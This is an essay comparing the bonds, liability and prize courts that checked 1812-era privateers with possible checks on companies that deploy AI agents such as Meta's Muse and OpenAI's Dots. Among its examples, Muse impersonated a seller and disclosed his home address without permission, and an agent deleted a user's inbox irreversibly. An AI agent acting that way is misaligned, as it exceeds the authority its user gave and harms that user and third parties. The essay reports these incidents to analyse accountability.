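# Bonds, liability and after-the-fact judgment as checks on companies that deploy AI agents, compared with the prize courts that governed privateers

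## Privateers, AI agents and the companies behind them

A privateer was a privately owned ship that a government licensed to capture enemy merchant vessels in wartime. The word also referred to the people who owned and sailed the ship. The licence, called a letter of marque or a commission, distinguished privateers from pirates, who took ships for gain without any government's authority. Such licences were an ordinary part of war at sea for centuries. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Letters of marque* dates the earliest to 1293 and the abolition of privateering to 1856.

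Governments that licensed private owners to seize property at sea ran the risk that a crew far from home would take a ship it had no right to take. They tried to limit this risk by requiring owners to post a bond before the ship sailed, holding them liable for wrongful damage, and forbidding them to sell anything captured until a court had ruled. AI agents, which are programs that spend money, send messages and change data on someone's behalf with little supervision, pose a similar danger because the companies behind them earn money from activity that can harm other people. How far bonds, liability and later judgment could check those companies depends on how well the old system worked and how closely an agent's actions resemble a capture at sea.

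### Private ships in public wars

In the Middle Ages, a letter of marque was a remedy for a private wrong. With his ruler's permission, a merchant who had suffered a loss at foreign hands could recover it by seizing property from the offender's countrymen. Governments later used these letters for their own military purposes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Letters of Marque and Reprisal (Part 1)* (2025). Privateers appealed to governments because they saved money. A navy is expensive even in peacetime, but privateers' owners fitted out their ships at their own expense and earned their money from what they captured, so a state with a small fleet could harm an enemy's trade while spending very little. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh (2015), in *Privateers! Their History and Future*, count around 700 licensed American privateers in the Revolution, compared with about 100 ships in the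 official navy. When the United States went to war with Britain again in June 1812, its navy had eight seaworthy ships.

The owners were investors who mostly stayed ashore. They hired a captain, who decided what to chase. The owners typically kept half the shares in whatever the ship took, and the captain and crew divided the other half. On ships fitted out purely for raiding, the crew had no wages and earned nothing unless they made a capture.

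The privateer *Comet* of Baltimore was among the first to sail in the War of 1812. The U.S. Congress' *An Act concerning Letters of Marque, Prizes, and Prize Goods*, of 26 June 1812, required its owners to file their names, places of residence and a description of the ship, and to post a bond of 5,000 or 10,000 dollars, depending on the size of the crew. They received their commission on 29 June. The *Comet* left Baltimore harbour on 12 July, and on 26 July its crew took their first prize, the 400-ton *Henry*. A prize is a ship or cargo captured in war and claimed by its captor. Captors usually sent the captured vessel to a friendly port under a small crew, and nobody could lawfully disturb the cargo before a court had heard the case. If the court found the capture lawful, it condemned the prize, which gave the captors title, and the prize was auctioned. If not, the court could order restitution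 to the owner, and could add damages if the captor had lacked reasonable grounds for suspicion. The first two American captures of the war failed in court because the captured skippers had not yet had a chance to learn that there was a war.

Successful privateering paid well, even though taxes, duties and auctioneers' fees typically took half the value of a prize. When the *Comet* took another British ship, the *Hopewell*, an able seaman with two shares received $210.78, about seven months' pay in other work. Captain Boyle received $1,686.24 for his sixteen shares. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh cite an estimate that the *Comet*'s owners received $220,000 from its prizes, ransoms and cargoes over the whole war. A typical privateer cost around $25,000 to fit out, before wage advances.

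### What an AI agent does in late 2026

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes actions such as making payments, deleting data or sending messages without a person approving each step. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, contrasts it with a language model that produces text on request. The agent receives an open-ended goal, draws up a plan, and uses outside tools such as search engines and spreadsheets to carry it out.

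Ordinary consumers can now buy this as a service. OpenAI's Dots browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and on 2 December 2026 they became available on the company's $20-a-month plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent finds that a television the user bought some weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Meta's rival agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada in about six weeks. They use it most often for shopping, with an average purchase of over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*).

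A user who asks Muse to find a gift can close the app while the agent compares products. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) explains that Meta requires a separate approval for each purchase, so the agent has to return to the user at checkout. Dots work in much the same way. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and confirms with a fingerprint or face scan.

A person still takes the last step in a purchase, though perhaps not for long. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases entirely, within limits they set beforehand on spending, category or time. Asking users to approve every small action may also lead them to agree by reflex, Meta's executives told Axios. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a compromise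 in which Muse asks about sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised.

These permissions are the closest thing an agent has to a commission, and Muse's users can limit them to one task, service, transaction or period of time. A government could authorise a captain to take a stranger's ship, but a user can only pass on their own authority, which does not extend to a shop's website or another person's files. Steele reports that Amazon moved almost immediately to block Muse from shopping on its site, and that United Airlines announced restrictions on agents in November.

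### Who profits, who acts and who gets hurt

The developer is the company that builds the AI model or the agent. The deployer is the company that puts the agent to work and gives it authority over accounts, data or money. For Muse and Dots, one company fills both roles, and the user is the customer who connects the accounts. In business, the developer and deployer are often different companies. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes a hypothetical agent that writes on behalf of an insurance claims adjuster, misreads a shared inbox, and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant. If the insurer had built that agent on another firm's model, that firm would be the developer, the insurer would be the deployer, and the adjuster would be the user. The claimant, who had no part in setting up the agent, is a third party.

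Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) relays a Guardian report about a keyboard for sale on Facebook Marketplace in Toronto. Muse, Meta's AI agent, answered a buyer in the name of the seller, Matt Robb, agreed on a price and sent Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was outside, Muse replied "yep I'm here!" Robb knew nothing of the exchange. He had entered the address as a pickup location but said that he had never given Muse permission to share it. The buyer, who thought he had been writing to Robb, waited 20 minutes and left.

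The harm was small, but it came from an old problem that economists call the principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates a task to another and cannot fully see how the other carries it out. Kolt finds the same features in AI agents, especially unequal information and discretion. Shipowners faced both as well. In January 1815 the captain of the privateer *Saranac* was instructed to sail from Bermuda to Barbados and on to Madeira, and to use his judgment off the African coast.

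A privateer's owner could choose the captain and write his contract, but the merchant whose ship the captain seized had no such control. Losses to outsiders like the merchant are the harder part of the problem, for both privateers and AI agents. The party that profits delegates the work and does not see it done, and the person who bears the loss often has no contract with either the profiting party or its agent that could set terms in advance.

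### Bond, liability and judgment

The American law of 1812 applied three checks to this problem. The first was the bond, a promise to pay a stated sum if someone breaks the conditions of a licence or contract, backed by money or by a guarantor called a surety. A surety who has to pay can recover the money from the party that defaulted, whereas an insurer absorbs the loss. Congress required at least two sureties with no interest in the ship. Britain's *Naval Prize, etc. Act 1756* similarly provided for commissions to owners who gave the customary "Bail and Security". Whatever happened on the voyage, someone within the court's reach had already promised to pay, up to the stated sum.

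Liability is the duty to pay for harm one has wrongfully caused. In 1812 it fell on a privateer's owners and commanders, and on the ship itself, which a court could sell to satisfy a judgment. Owners who expect to pay for bad captures have a reason to hire a careful captain and give him clear orders, and they can decide for themselves how much to spend on care. Li regards it as settled that AI agents are not legal persons anywhere, and that the law therefore attributes their actions to their owners. There is still much to dispute about who is liable when several companies contributed to an agent.

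Somebody must also decide what happened and whether it was wrongful. This adjudicator can be a person, body or program, but it must be independent of the deployer. An action is wrongful if the agent took, spent, deleted, blocked or altered something without the right to do so. For privateers, the adjudicator was the prize court. It had to establish the facts itself because the captors stood to gain from calling a neutral ship an enemy one.

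Bonds and after-the-fact rulings are each weak alone. Without a ruling, nobody knows whether a bond is due, and a ruling against owners who have already spent the money may bring the merchant nothing. Card payments already combine the two in a modest way. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises that purchases through its agents keep the existing card protections for eligible disputes, and Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Visa handles refunds and chargebacks (reversals of disputed card payments). These protections may well be enough for an unwanted pair of shoes, but they do nothing for Robb, whose complaint was about an address.

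### Where the comparison strains

Privateers and AI agents differ most visibly in scale. The *Comet* made its first capture two weeks after it set sail, and a court could give a captured ship its own hearing. According to Meta, a quarter of Muse's 10 million users use it daily. Each of those roughly 2.5 million people may set off a string of actions that lasts seconds. Kolt doubts that the usual methods of monitoring and enforcement will work on software that operates at such speed and volume and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

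Captures were also easier to undo. A captured ship could stay in port with its cargo intact until the judge ruled, and then be returned to its owner. But a captain short of men could ransom a prize back to its master at sea, as Boyle did at least four times for $5,000 each, and the law also allowed him to sink it. Some of an agent's actions can be reversed, such as a purchase that a shop agrees to refund, but an agent that gives a stranger someone's address can't undo the disclosure. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory, an act Li called "autonomous, immediate, and irreversible".

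Privateers and AI companies also make their money differently. A privateer profited from the captured property itself, and a wrongly taken cargo could fetch as much as a lawful one, so a court that refused condemnation took away the whole gain. OpenAI collects its subscription whether or not an agent blunders, and nobody earned anything from the loss of Yue's inbox, so there is no prize to withhold. Carelessness is the more likely fault with agents, and the remedy has to add a cost. Meta's plan to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps to complete a sale is closer to prize money, because it rewards the company for each transaction, including the ones that users regret. The agent itself, unlike a captain with sixteen shares, has no stake to lose, so any penalty has to work through the companies.

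Privateers' owners could not gain title to a prize or sell it without the court's ruling, so they had a strong reason to bring the case themselves. A company that deploys an AI agent can keep its revenue without anyone's approval, which leaves the injured person to discover what happened and complain.

That person may then have little to show a judge. A prize court could examine the ship and its papers and question its officers and crew, but a court judging an agent's actions has a record only if someone kept one. Li notes that after the inbox deletion it was not straightforward to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, because the audit trail was thin and the software was nondeterministic, meaning that the same instruction could produce different actions. Running the agent again therefore proves little, and the company whose conduct is in dispute may hold the fullest record.

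## How a prize court judged a capture

A captured merchant ship usually reached port with most of the evidence still on board. Its papers named an owner, a cargo and a destination, and its officers and crew knew whether those papers were true. Between about 1750 and 1815, British and American prize courts relied on both. They collected the papers, questioned the crew in writing as soon as they could, and withheld the captor's money until a judge had ruled.

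Joseph Story, a justice of the US Supreme Court, set out the procedure in an 1816 note, *On the Practice in Prize Causes*, and a much longer one a year later, *Additional Note on the Principles and Practice in Prize Causes*. Both were appendices to Henry Wheaton's volumes of the court's decisions in the U.S. Reports. Wheaton wrote in his preface that he hoped the first note would curb irregularities caused by inexperience. Story took most of his rules from the British courts and complained that some American district courts ignored them, so his notes are better evidence of how a careful court worked than of how courts worked in general.

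### Why captors went to court

All rights in a prize belonged first to the government, which granted them to captors who held a commission. Story's *Additional Note* explains that under British law, until a court condemned a captured ship, the original owner could reclaim it from anyone who held it. Anyone who bought the ship from the captor before then risked losing it.

Buying a captured ship was much safer after a court had condemned it. *Early Prize Court Procedure* (Deak and Jessup, 1934) finds general agreement from at least the seventeenth century that a prize judgment followed by a court sale gave the buyer a good title against the whole world. Governments also had a reason to keep their courts orderly, because a foreign government that objected to the proceedings could refuse to recognise the title, which would make later prizes harder to sell. Some lawyers held that an enemy ship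 became the captor's property as soon as he took it or brought it to a safe place, but captors almost always sought a judgment because it settled any dispute about ownership.

Courts punished captors who did not wait for a judgment. In 1602 the English judge Sir Julius Caesar ordered the return of a Dutch ship, the *White Dove*, and imposed a £100 penalty on captors who had disposed of its goods without a judgment. By Story's time, captors who needlessly sold a prize before judgment could forfeit it to the government, even if the capture was lawful.

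Captors needed a prize court's judgment, so the court could examine a capture before a merchant in another country had found out who took his ship or which court had power over the captor.

Some captors still delayed starting proceedings. Anyone with an interest in the property could ask the court for a monition, an order that summoned the captors to begin them. If the captors ignored it, or could not show why the property was lawful prize, the court returned it to whoever proved they owned it. An owner could use the same order to seek compensation when the captors had lost or destroyed his ship through their fault. No statute set a deadline for these complaints, though courts refused to hear very old ones. A judge who learned of a seizure in some other way had to order proceedings himself.

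### Bringing in the ship and its papers

An officer called the prize master commanded the small crew that sailed a prize into port. Steigelman's *The Promise and Perils of Prize Law* (2022) describes the usual party as a young officer and a few sailors, who also had to stop the captured crew from retaking the ship. The party had to be large enough to handle the ship alone, because the captured sailors had no duty to help. The ship had to go to a port where it could lie safely without unloading.

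England at first had too few prize courts. It was impractical for a captain in the West Indies to sail home for every trial, so the government gradually set up vice-admiralty courts in the colonies and the Mediterranean. The American rebels needed their own courts, and in November 1775 Congress recommended that the states create them and provided for appeals to Congress itself, according to the *Editorial Note* in the Legal Papers of John Adams. Federal district courts later took over prize cases.

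Captors were not allowed to disturb the cargo, or "break bulk", though Story allows exceptions for necessity. A judge expected them to explain anything they had removed before he would go on with the case. A French ordinance of 1681 forbade anyone to open a chest, bale or barrel from a prize before judgment, or to buy anything from it. Offenders had to repay four times the value and faced corporal punishment. Deak and Jessup argue that such rules mainly protected the share of the prize due to the crown or the admiralty, and that neutral merchants' interests probably came to matter more only as their governments protested more. The rules also kept the cargo intact for the court. A judge who doubted what a ship was carrying could order officials to unload it and list the contents.

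The ship's papers needed similar protection. President Madison instructed American privateers in the War of 1812 to send the judge the captured master, at least one other principal person from the ship, and every document on board. Someone present at the capture had to swear that the papers were as received, with nothing added or removed. According to Story's first note, ship's papers did not count as evidence if the captors handed them over only after the crew had been examined.

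### Thirty-two questions

Once the ship was in port, the captors notified the judge or his commissioners, local officials who questioned the captured crew on oath. The commissioners used "standing interrogatories", a fixed list of questions for every case. NCGenWeb's *Standing Interrogatories* reproduces Britain's list for its war with the United States. The American list that Story printed has thirty-two questions.

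Several of the questions put to witnesses concern residence. The first is where the witness was born, where he has lived for the last seven years and where his wife and family live. Later questions are much the same, but about the master and the ship's owners. A prize court generally treated a merchant as belonging to the country where he lived, wherever he was born, so the answers could decide whether a cargo was neutral or hostile.

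Other questions were designed to expose a disguise. The commissioners asked which flags the ship carried and why, and whether it had changed course when the captor came into view. They also asked whether anyone had burned papers or thrown them into the sea, or had signed a second bill of lading (the receipt that lists a cargo and names its recipient) that differed from the one on board. Last, they asked the witness to tell them everything else he knew about the true owners and destination.

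The commissioners questioned each witness separately, so that the crew could not agree on a story, and lawyers could not coach the witnesses. Agents for both sides could attend. The commissioner read each sheet of answers back to the witness, who then signed it. A witness who refused to answer fully could go to prison. The commissioners then sealed the answers and sent them to the court with any papers the captors had not already filed. According to Deak and Jessup, British statutes gave the judges five days from the filing of a claim to complete the examination.

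Both sides risked losing evidence if they delayed. Once the commissioners had sent the depositions to the judge, the captors needed a special order to produce more of the crew as witnesses. If the owner's side hid a sailor for two or three days after the ship arrived and then offered him as a witness, the commissioners might refuse to hear him.

All this depended on the captors bringing in witnesses, and some did not. In *United States v. The Ariadne*, in the District Court for Pennsylvania, the captor was a navy ship, the *Argus*, but the duty was the same for a privateer. The *Ariadne* was an American ship taking American flour to Cadiz. It carried a British document that promised safe passage to ships supplying Spain and Portugal, and its owners planned to send their proceeds to London in bills of exchange. The captain of the *Argus* sent the ship into Philadelphia without any witnesses.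 He had kept its master on the *Argus*, and the master arrived from New York only after the hearing had started, too late for a lawful examination. The printed report is dated February 1812, which must be a mistake, since the *Ariadne*'s papers are from September of that year.

Judge Peters called this "a most unwarrantable misconduct" and said that such cases had multiplied, so his court had made a rule to stop them. If an owner had claimed the property, the captor's neglect would not delay the owner's case. If nobody had claimed it, the court would halt all steps towards condemnation. The second provision would have hurt captors most, because an unclaimed prize was normally the easiest to win, and they could not sell it without a judgment.

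Peters also held that neither the British document nor the bills of exchange made the voyage unlawful. The Supreme Court later took a stricter view of such documents. Story cites the Court's ruling on the *Ariadne* for the principle that sailing under an enemy's licence was enough for condemnation. The owners' innocence was therefore less clear than Peters thought, but the captain still had a duty to send in witnesses.

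### The captor's claim and the owner's answer

The captor opened his case by filing a libel, a formal statement of claim that alleged only that the ship was a prize. He did not have to give reasons, and he could use any fact that came out in the inquiry. Story admits that this was a great advantage but thinks two rules made up for it. A captor whose inquiry produced nothing was liable for costs and damages, and captors could offer their own evidence only in unusual circumstances.

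As soon as the captor filed his libel, the court took legal custody of the ship. In the United States, the court's marshal held the property and was liable for any loss his negligence caused. English courts usually left the property with the captors, who held it as agents of the court, and the court could take it back.

The court then issued a public notice called a monition. American officials fixed a copy to the captured ship's mast and published it in local newspapers, and anyone with an interest in the ship or its cargo usually had at least twenty days to come forward. In London, the notice was posted at the Royal Exchange. Few foreign owners could have seen these notices in time, but the ship's master or another agent could claim on their behalf.

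A claimant had to swear an affidavit that the property was his when it was shipped and when it was captured, and would be his if the court returned it. He had to swear this before reading the ship's papers or the crew's testimony, so that he could not fit his story to them. Courts rejected claims from strangers who hoped to profit from an acquittal, and from enemies unless a licence, treaty or similar act of government protected them.

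If nobody claimed the property, the court normally waited a year and a day, then treated it as abandoned and condemned it. The court could condemn it sooner if the evidence clearly pointed to an enemy owner. So an owner who stayed silent could lose an innocent ship, even though the captor had to start the case.

### Judging the ship on its own evidence

At the first hearing, the judge considered only the ship's papers and the crew's answers. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed this rule in *The Dos Hermanos* (1817), and Justice Story regarded it as essential to prize law. Lawyers spoke of deciding a ship's fate "out of her own mouth". During the War of 1812, some American district courts had let the crew testify in person long after their first examination, which gave the owners time to explain away awkward facts or prepare a new defence.

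The rule also protected owners, because the court would not ordinarily condemn a ship on its captor's word. The British government gave another reason for the rule in 1916, when it wanted to abandon it. It argued that ship's papers had been a reliable guide in the age of sail because the merchant who received a cargo could not get instructions by telegraph or fast mail. Deak and Jessup counter that merchants had been disguising enemy goods with neutral papers since very early times, and that English courts had long admitted outside evidence when the papers looked suspicious.

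Judges did not accept a ship's papers as evidence until someone in a position to know had sworn to them, and they could ask an experienced seaman to check whether the courses and winds in the log fitted the ship's supposed destination. The crew's evidence also had weaknesses. In 1753 a group of French jurists complained that captors could frighten, trick or bribe sailors. They thought it unfair to condemn a neutral merchant on such testimony when all he could do to protect his goods was put the papers in order.

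To recover captured property, the owner had to prove that it was neutral. If he failed, the court condemned it. Where there was no evidence of ownership, the court presumed that the property belonged to the enemy. It presumed the same of goods on an enemy ship unless documents clearly showed a neutral owner.

The owner had to prove that his property was neutral, partly because he had the bills of sale and business letters, while the captor had only what he found on board. Story reports a similar argument for refusing to recognise wartime sales of goods already at sea: if courts accepted them, everything leaving an enemy port would acquire a neutral owner on paper, and nobody could detect the fraud. Once the owner had proved neutrality, the captor could avoid damages only by showing probable cause for the capture.

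### Further proof

If the papers and the crew's answers left a real doubt, the judge could order "further proof", which let in new evidence such as affidavits and letters between the buyer and seller. He could allow it from the owner alone or from both sides. Further proof was necessary, for example, when the master could give no account of the cargo, when the papers described goods as neutral without naming an owner, or when the owner had bought his ship in the enemy's country.

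An honest merchant could use the extra time for further proof to correct a mistake, but one who had used false papers, destroyed documents or concealed an enemy's share in the cargo lost the right to it. If his case needed further proof, the court condemned his property as it would have condemned an enemy's.

According to Story, when a court required further proof, it never awarded costs to an owner who won, and it generally awarded the captors theirs. A neutral merchant with carelessly written papers might therefore recover his ship but still have to pay the expenses of the privateer that had seized it.

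Goods could also spoil while the lawyers waited for letters from abroad. The court could order a sale of anything perishable and hold the proceeds until it reached a decision. It was much less willing to hand the goods to one side in return for security. Story held that no cargo should be released on bail before a full hearing unless everyone agreed, because some claimants with bad titles had fraudulently obtained goods at too low a valuation. Peters seems to have been more flexible. Because of the delay, the season and the condition of the *Ariadne*, he let its owners give security for the appraised value of the ship and cargo and take both before his final decision.

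### Judgment, sale and appeal

When an American court condemned a prize, the marshal sold it. English courts usually authorised the privateer's master to hold the sale and report the proceeds. The court also decided which ships had taken part in the capture, and nobody could safely pay out the money until the court had ordered a distribution.

If the judge ordered restitution after the goods had been sold, captors who had acted fairly owed the owner only what the sale had raised. If the goods had been worth more, the innocent owner bore the difference.

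Either side could appeal, and American cases could go from the district court to a circuit court and then to the Supreme Court. European treaties had guaranteed appeals since the seventeenth century, usually with a decision due within about three months. Under most of these treaties, an owner who had won could take his property away in return for security while an appeal was pending, but a captor who had won had to wait. Under Story's American rules, by contrast, a captor who had won could generally take the condemned property or its proceeds on bail.

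In the case of the *Lusanna*, the trial began quickly but the dispute lasted a long time. The New Hampshire privateer *McClary* captured the Massachusetts brigantine on 30 October 1777, on its way from London to Halifax. The captors filed their libel on 11 November, the owner's side filed its claims on 1 December, and the trial began on 16 December, 47 days after the capture. John Adams, the future president, argued for the owner, Elisha Doane.

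Doane was in trouble because his son-in-law, Shearjashub Bourne, had registered the ship as his own while looking after Doane's business in London. Bourne had also petitioned the British Treasury, claiming to be a persecuted loyalist, in the hope of recovering another of Doane's cargoes. The petition came up at the trial, and the editors of Adams's papers believe it did much to turn the jury against Doane. The court also refused to hear Bourne or the ship's master because they had an interest in the result, although Story's rules said a court should question the people on board first.

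Doane lost and appealed. New Hampshire's superior court heard the case in 1778, and it then went to the court of appeals that Congress had set up for prize cases. The dispute eventually reached the US Supreme Court, which began work in 1789, more than eleven years after the trial.

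## Who paid for a wrongful capture

A neutral merchant who won in a prize court got back his ship, or the money from its sale, but by then he might have lost a market, part of his cargo and months of his crew's wages. Under the American law of June 1812, he could hope to recover these losses from the privateer's bond, the privateering ship itself and its owners' personal wealth. How much he could recover from each depended on what the captors had done.

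### The bond

The U.S. Congress required a bond of $5,000, or $10,000 if the privateer had more than 150 men. The amount did not depend on the value of the ships the privateer might seize. The owners, the captain and the sureties who signed the bond promised that everyone on board would obey American laws and treaties and the president's instructions. They also promised to pay for any damage the ship did in breach of these rules, and to hand back the commission if the president revoked it.

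Congress wanted sureties with no stake in the ship, probably because an investor in a failed voyage would be short of money just when the bond fell due. An outside surety had no share in the prizes and could lose thousands of dollars if the captain was reckless, so he had good reason to look into the captain before vouching for him.

Britain and the United States had agreed on similar terms for each other's protection in *The Jay Treaty 1794*. The commander of a privateer from either country had to give security of £1,500, or £3,000 if he had more than 150 men. At the official American rate of $4.44 to the pound, these sums were worth about $6,700 and $13,300, so Congress asked for a quarter less in 1812. The treaty bound the commander and each surety "jointly and severally", so a creditor could demand the whole sum from any one of them.

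The American bond was payable to the United States, and the 1812 Act had no clause letting an injured merchant sue on it. Congress had included such a clause in an 1806 statute, which let anyone injured by a federal marshal sue on the marshal's bond in his own name, as the court explained in *Adler v. Newcomb*. The right to sue was less clear without such a clause, and the U.S. Supreme Court later had to consider whether a private litigant could sue on a court clerk's bond, signed in 1887, when no statute expressly allowed it. A merchant robbed by a privateer could sue its owners directly, but he probably needed the government's help to collect on the bond.

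The government could also sue when no merchant had lost anything. On 15 December 1813, at St. Johns in British territory, the schooner *George* took on British goods that Americans were forbidden to import. Two days later, the eventual defendants signed the bond for the privateer *Fly*. In January the *Fly*'s crew pretended to capture the *George* and brought it into Ellsworth, Maine, so that the smuggled goods would arrive as prize. The United States sued for the money due on the bond, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Greeley and others v. The United States* (1823) that a staged capture broke the promise to obey the law. The Court also refused the defendants a hearing in equity, in which a judge might have reduced the debt to a fairer sum.

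### The ship and the owners' own money

The smaller bond, $5,000, was no more than Captain Boyle of the *Comet* charged to ransom a single prize. The *Comet*'s owners are thought to have received $220,000 over the whole war, so the smaller bond was a little over 2 per cent of that and the larger bond, $10,000, was less than 5 per cent. But few privateers did so well. Bainbridge (2025), in *The Law and Economics of An Act to Encourage Privateering Associations*, cites an estimate that 73 per cent of the privateers commissioned in 1812 failed to make a profit. Paying $5,000 on top of a failed investment would have hurt their owners.

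The ship was worth more than the bond. Bainbridge puts the cost of fitting out a privateer at about $40,000, well above the $25,000 that Tabarrok and Nowrasteh give. Neither figure is quite what a court could have got by selling the ship, since some of the money presumably went on food and gunpowder. The ship was also poor security because its owners sent it into danger, and the Royal Navy captured or destroyed many American privateers. A merchant who won his case after the ship was lost could not be paid from its sale.

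That left the owners' own wealth, and the Act did not limit how much of it a merchant could claim. Most privateers belonged to partnerships, and a partner was personally liable for all the firm's debts. The investors behind the *Comet* were rich Baltimore men, so a merchant with a good claim against them could expect to be paid even if the ship had sunk.

In 1814 New York's legislature tried to change this by allowing investors to form privateering companies whose shareholders would risk only a limited sum. Courts read similar words in an earlier statute to mean that a shareholder could lose his investment plus an amount equal to the face value of his shares, but no more. If such a company had owned the *Comet*, a merchant could have pursued the ship and the company's other property, but not the shareholders' houses. The law came late in the war, when the British blockade had tightened, and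 in *How the Business of Privateering Contributed to the Evolution of Corporate Law* Bainbridge reports that he found no evidence that anyone used it. Legislators evidently thought that unlimited liability was keeping smaller investors out of privateering, and they were willing to attract those investors at the expense of people with claims against the ships.

### When captors owed damages

Under the 1812 Act, a court that refused to condemn a prize could order restitution of all or part of the property. It could add damages and costs only if the captors had lacked probable cause or had otherwise acted unreasonably.

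An honest mistake therefore led to restitution without damages. Suppose a privateer stopped a neutral ship whose papers described the cargo as neutral but named no owner. The privateer's captain sent the ship into port, the cargo's owner proved his title with letters, and after four months the court returned his goods. The captain owed nothing for the delay because the papers had given him reasonable grounds for suspicion, so the merchant bore the cost.

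Probable cause protected captors because they had to decide at sea, often from papers that might be false. If they had been liable for every innocent ship they sent in, they would have let doubtful ones go, including some that belonged to the enemy. But a captain who already had some ground for suspicion had less reason to look further, since the merchant would bear most of the loss from the delay if the ship was innocent. He still had some reason to, because an innocent ship earned him nothing and took away the sailors he had put aboard to sail it.

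Captors without that protection could owe large sums. In *William Maley v. Jared Shattuck* (1806), which concerned a naval officer, the Supreme Court held that a commander who seized a ship without probable cause owed its full value, plus damages and costs, even if a stronger force had since taken it from him. The owner did not have to seek compensation from the second captor.

A merchant's chances also depended on which country's court heard his case. In November 1817 a Venezuelan privateer captured a Spanish ship, which American sailors later seized near the mouth of the Mississippi and took to New Orleans. The district court there found that the privateer had illegally recruited men in the United States, and it ordered the captors to return the ship and pay $5,200 for plunder and a lost market. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *La Amistad de Rues* (1820), threw out the damages. Justice Story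 wrote that a neutral country's court could return property captured in breach of its neutrality, but that captors answered only to their own government for any excess. The Court also thought the evidence of illegal recruitment too doubtful and returned the ship to the captors.

### The robberies by the crew of the *Revenge*

In November 1812 the American privateer *Revenge* was flying English colours when it stopped a Portuguese brig, the *Triomphe de Mars*. The boarding officer glanced at the brig's papers, put a pistol to its captain's chest and ordered the trunks opened. After about four hours the men left with money, sugar, rigging and the sailors' clothes, and the brig went on to New York.

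That month the *Revenge* also fired two broadsides into the *Iris*, a Spanish ship bound from Havana to Cadiz. Captain Butler's men put its master and crew in irons and took 24,800 silver dollars, some 400 pounds of bullion and the clothes the prisoners were wearing. When the *Iris* headed for an American port to find more clothes, the *Revenge* caught it again. The privateersmen, who had already divided the silver among themselves, returned a few garments, told the master to sail for Cadiz and stay away from the American coast, and followed him for two days to make sure he did.

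The government prosecuted the robbers, but a jury acquitted them. The foreign merchants sued the owners of the *Revenge*. In *Dias et al. v. The Revenge* (1814), the federal circuit court in Pennsylvania had to decide whether the owners were liable for their crew's piracy.

Justice Bushrod Washington began with captures. He followed the Dutch jurist Bynkershoek, who thought that anyone who appoints a captain to take prizes must answer for any wrong the captain does in taking them, whether by mistake or on purpose. The owners were liable if a prize master damaged a ship through poor seamanship, or if the crew stole from the cargo, destroyed the papers or needlessly ill-treated their prisoners. Washington rejected one legal writer's argument that an owner's liability for a bad capture stopped at the value of the ship and the bond.

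The merchants' lawyers tried to bring the robberies under the same rule. They argued that a privateer's commission covered some neutral ships as well as enemy ones, so stopping the *Iris* was part of Butler's job, and the owners had given him the power he abused. Washington replied that Butler's job was to seize ships as prize of war. A captain who meant to do that would have studied the papers, put a prize master aboard and sent the ship to port for judgment. Butler did none of this, and nobody asked a court to condemn the silver. Washington concluded that the robberies fell outside the job the owners had given Butler, and that the owners could lose nothing beyond "the penalty of their bond, and the loss of their vessel". He upheld the district court's dismissal of the suits, so the merchants got nothing from them.

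The silver from the *Iris* alone was worth nearly five times the smaller bond. If Butler had sent the ship to Philadelphia as a prize and his men had stolen the silver on the way, the privateer's owners would have been liable for all of it. Because he robbed the ship and let it go, their liability was capped. Owners therefore risked larger losses from a crew that abused its commission than from one that ignored it. A company whose AI agent strays from its assigned task could similarly argue that its liability should be limited.

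Washington's rule has some merit. The crew kept all the silver, so the owners gained nothing from the robbery. They also already had reason to forbid it, because a crew busy robbing neutrals was not taking prizes. Washington called the owners as innocent as the merchants, but the owners, unlike the merchants, had a say in who commanded the *Revenge*. He also accepted that captains and crews generally could not pay for such losses, and called this "a misfortune for which the tribunals of no country can supply a remedy", though making the owners pay would have been a remedy.

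### The plunder of the *Amiable Nancy*

The *Amiable Nancy*, a Haitian schooner, left Port-au-Prince for Bermuda in October 1814 carrying corn. Bad weather drove it towards Antigua, and on about 4 November a boat's crew from the American privateer *Scourge* boarded it. Within ten minutes, Samuel Lathrop, the privateer's captain of marines, told the lieutenant in charge that the schooner was Haitian and its papers were in order. The lieutenant let his men keep plundering for two hours. They broke open trunks, knocked down the supercargo (the merchant's agent on board, who managed the cargo), and took clothes, money, poultry and the ship's papers.

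Losing the schooner's papers, which were worth nothing to the thieves, cost its owner more than anything else they took. A British warship seized the schooner at Antigua because it had no papers. Afraid of losing everything, the supercargo agreed to pay the British captors $1,000 and the legal charges to get it back.

The owner and crew of the schooner sued the *Scourge*'s owners for $15,000. The district court asked its deputy clerk and two merchants, one chosen by each side, to assess the loss, and they arrived at $10,746.67. The court accepted their figure and added $750 for personal injuries, $1,000 for the supercargo's commission and $750 for lawyers' fees. On appeal, the circuit court cut the award to $2,879.64 plus the same fees. The victims then appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, which decided *The Amiable Nancy* in March 1818. To the nearest dollar, the three courts allowed the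 following sums, leaving aside court costs:

| Loss | District court | Circuit court | Supreme Court |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ransom, legal charges and raising cash at Antigua | $2,128 | 0 | $730 |
| Fall in the value of the corn | $1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Expenses while detained at Antigua | $414 | $370 | $414 |
| Plundered money and goods | $799 | $729 | $729 |
| Loss from the broken voyage | $3,500 | 0 | 0 |
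| Personal injuries | $750 | $750 | $750 |
| Supercargo's commission | $1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Supercargo's expenses for the lawsuit | $1,500 | $750 | $750 |
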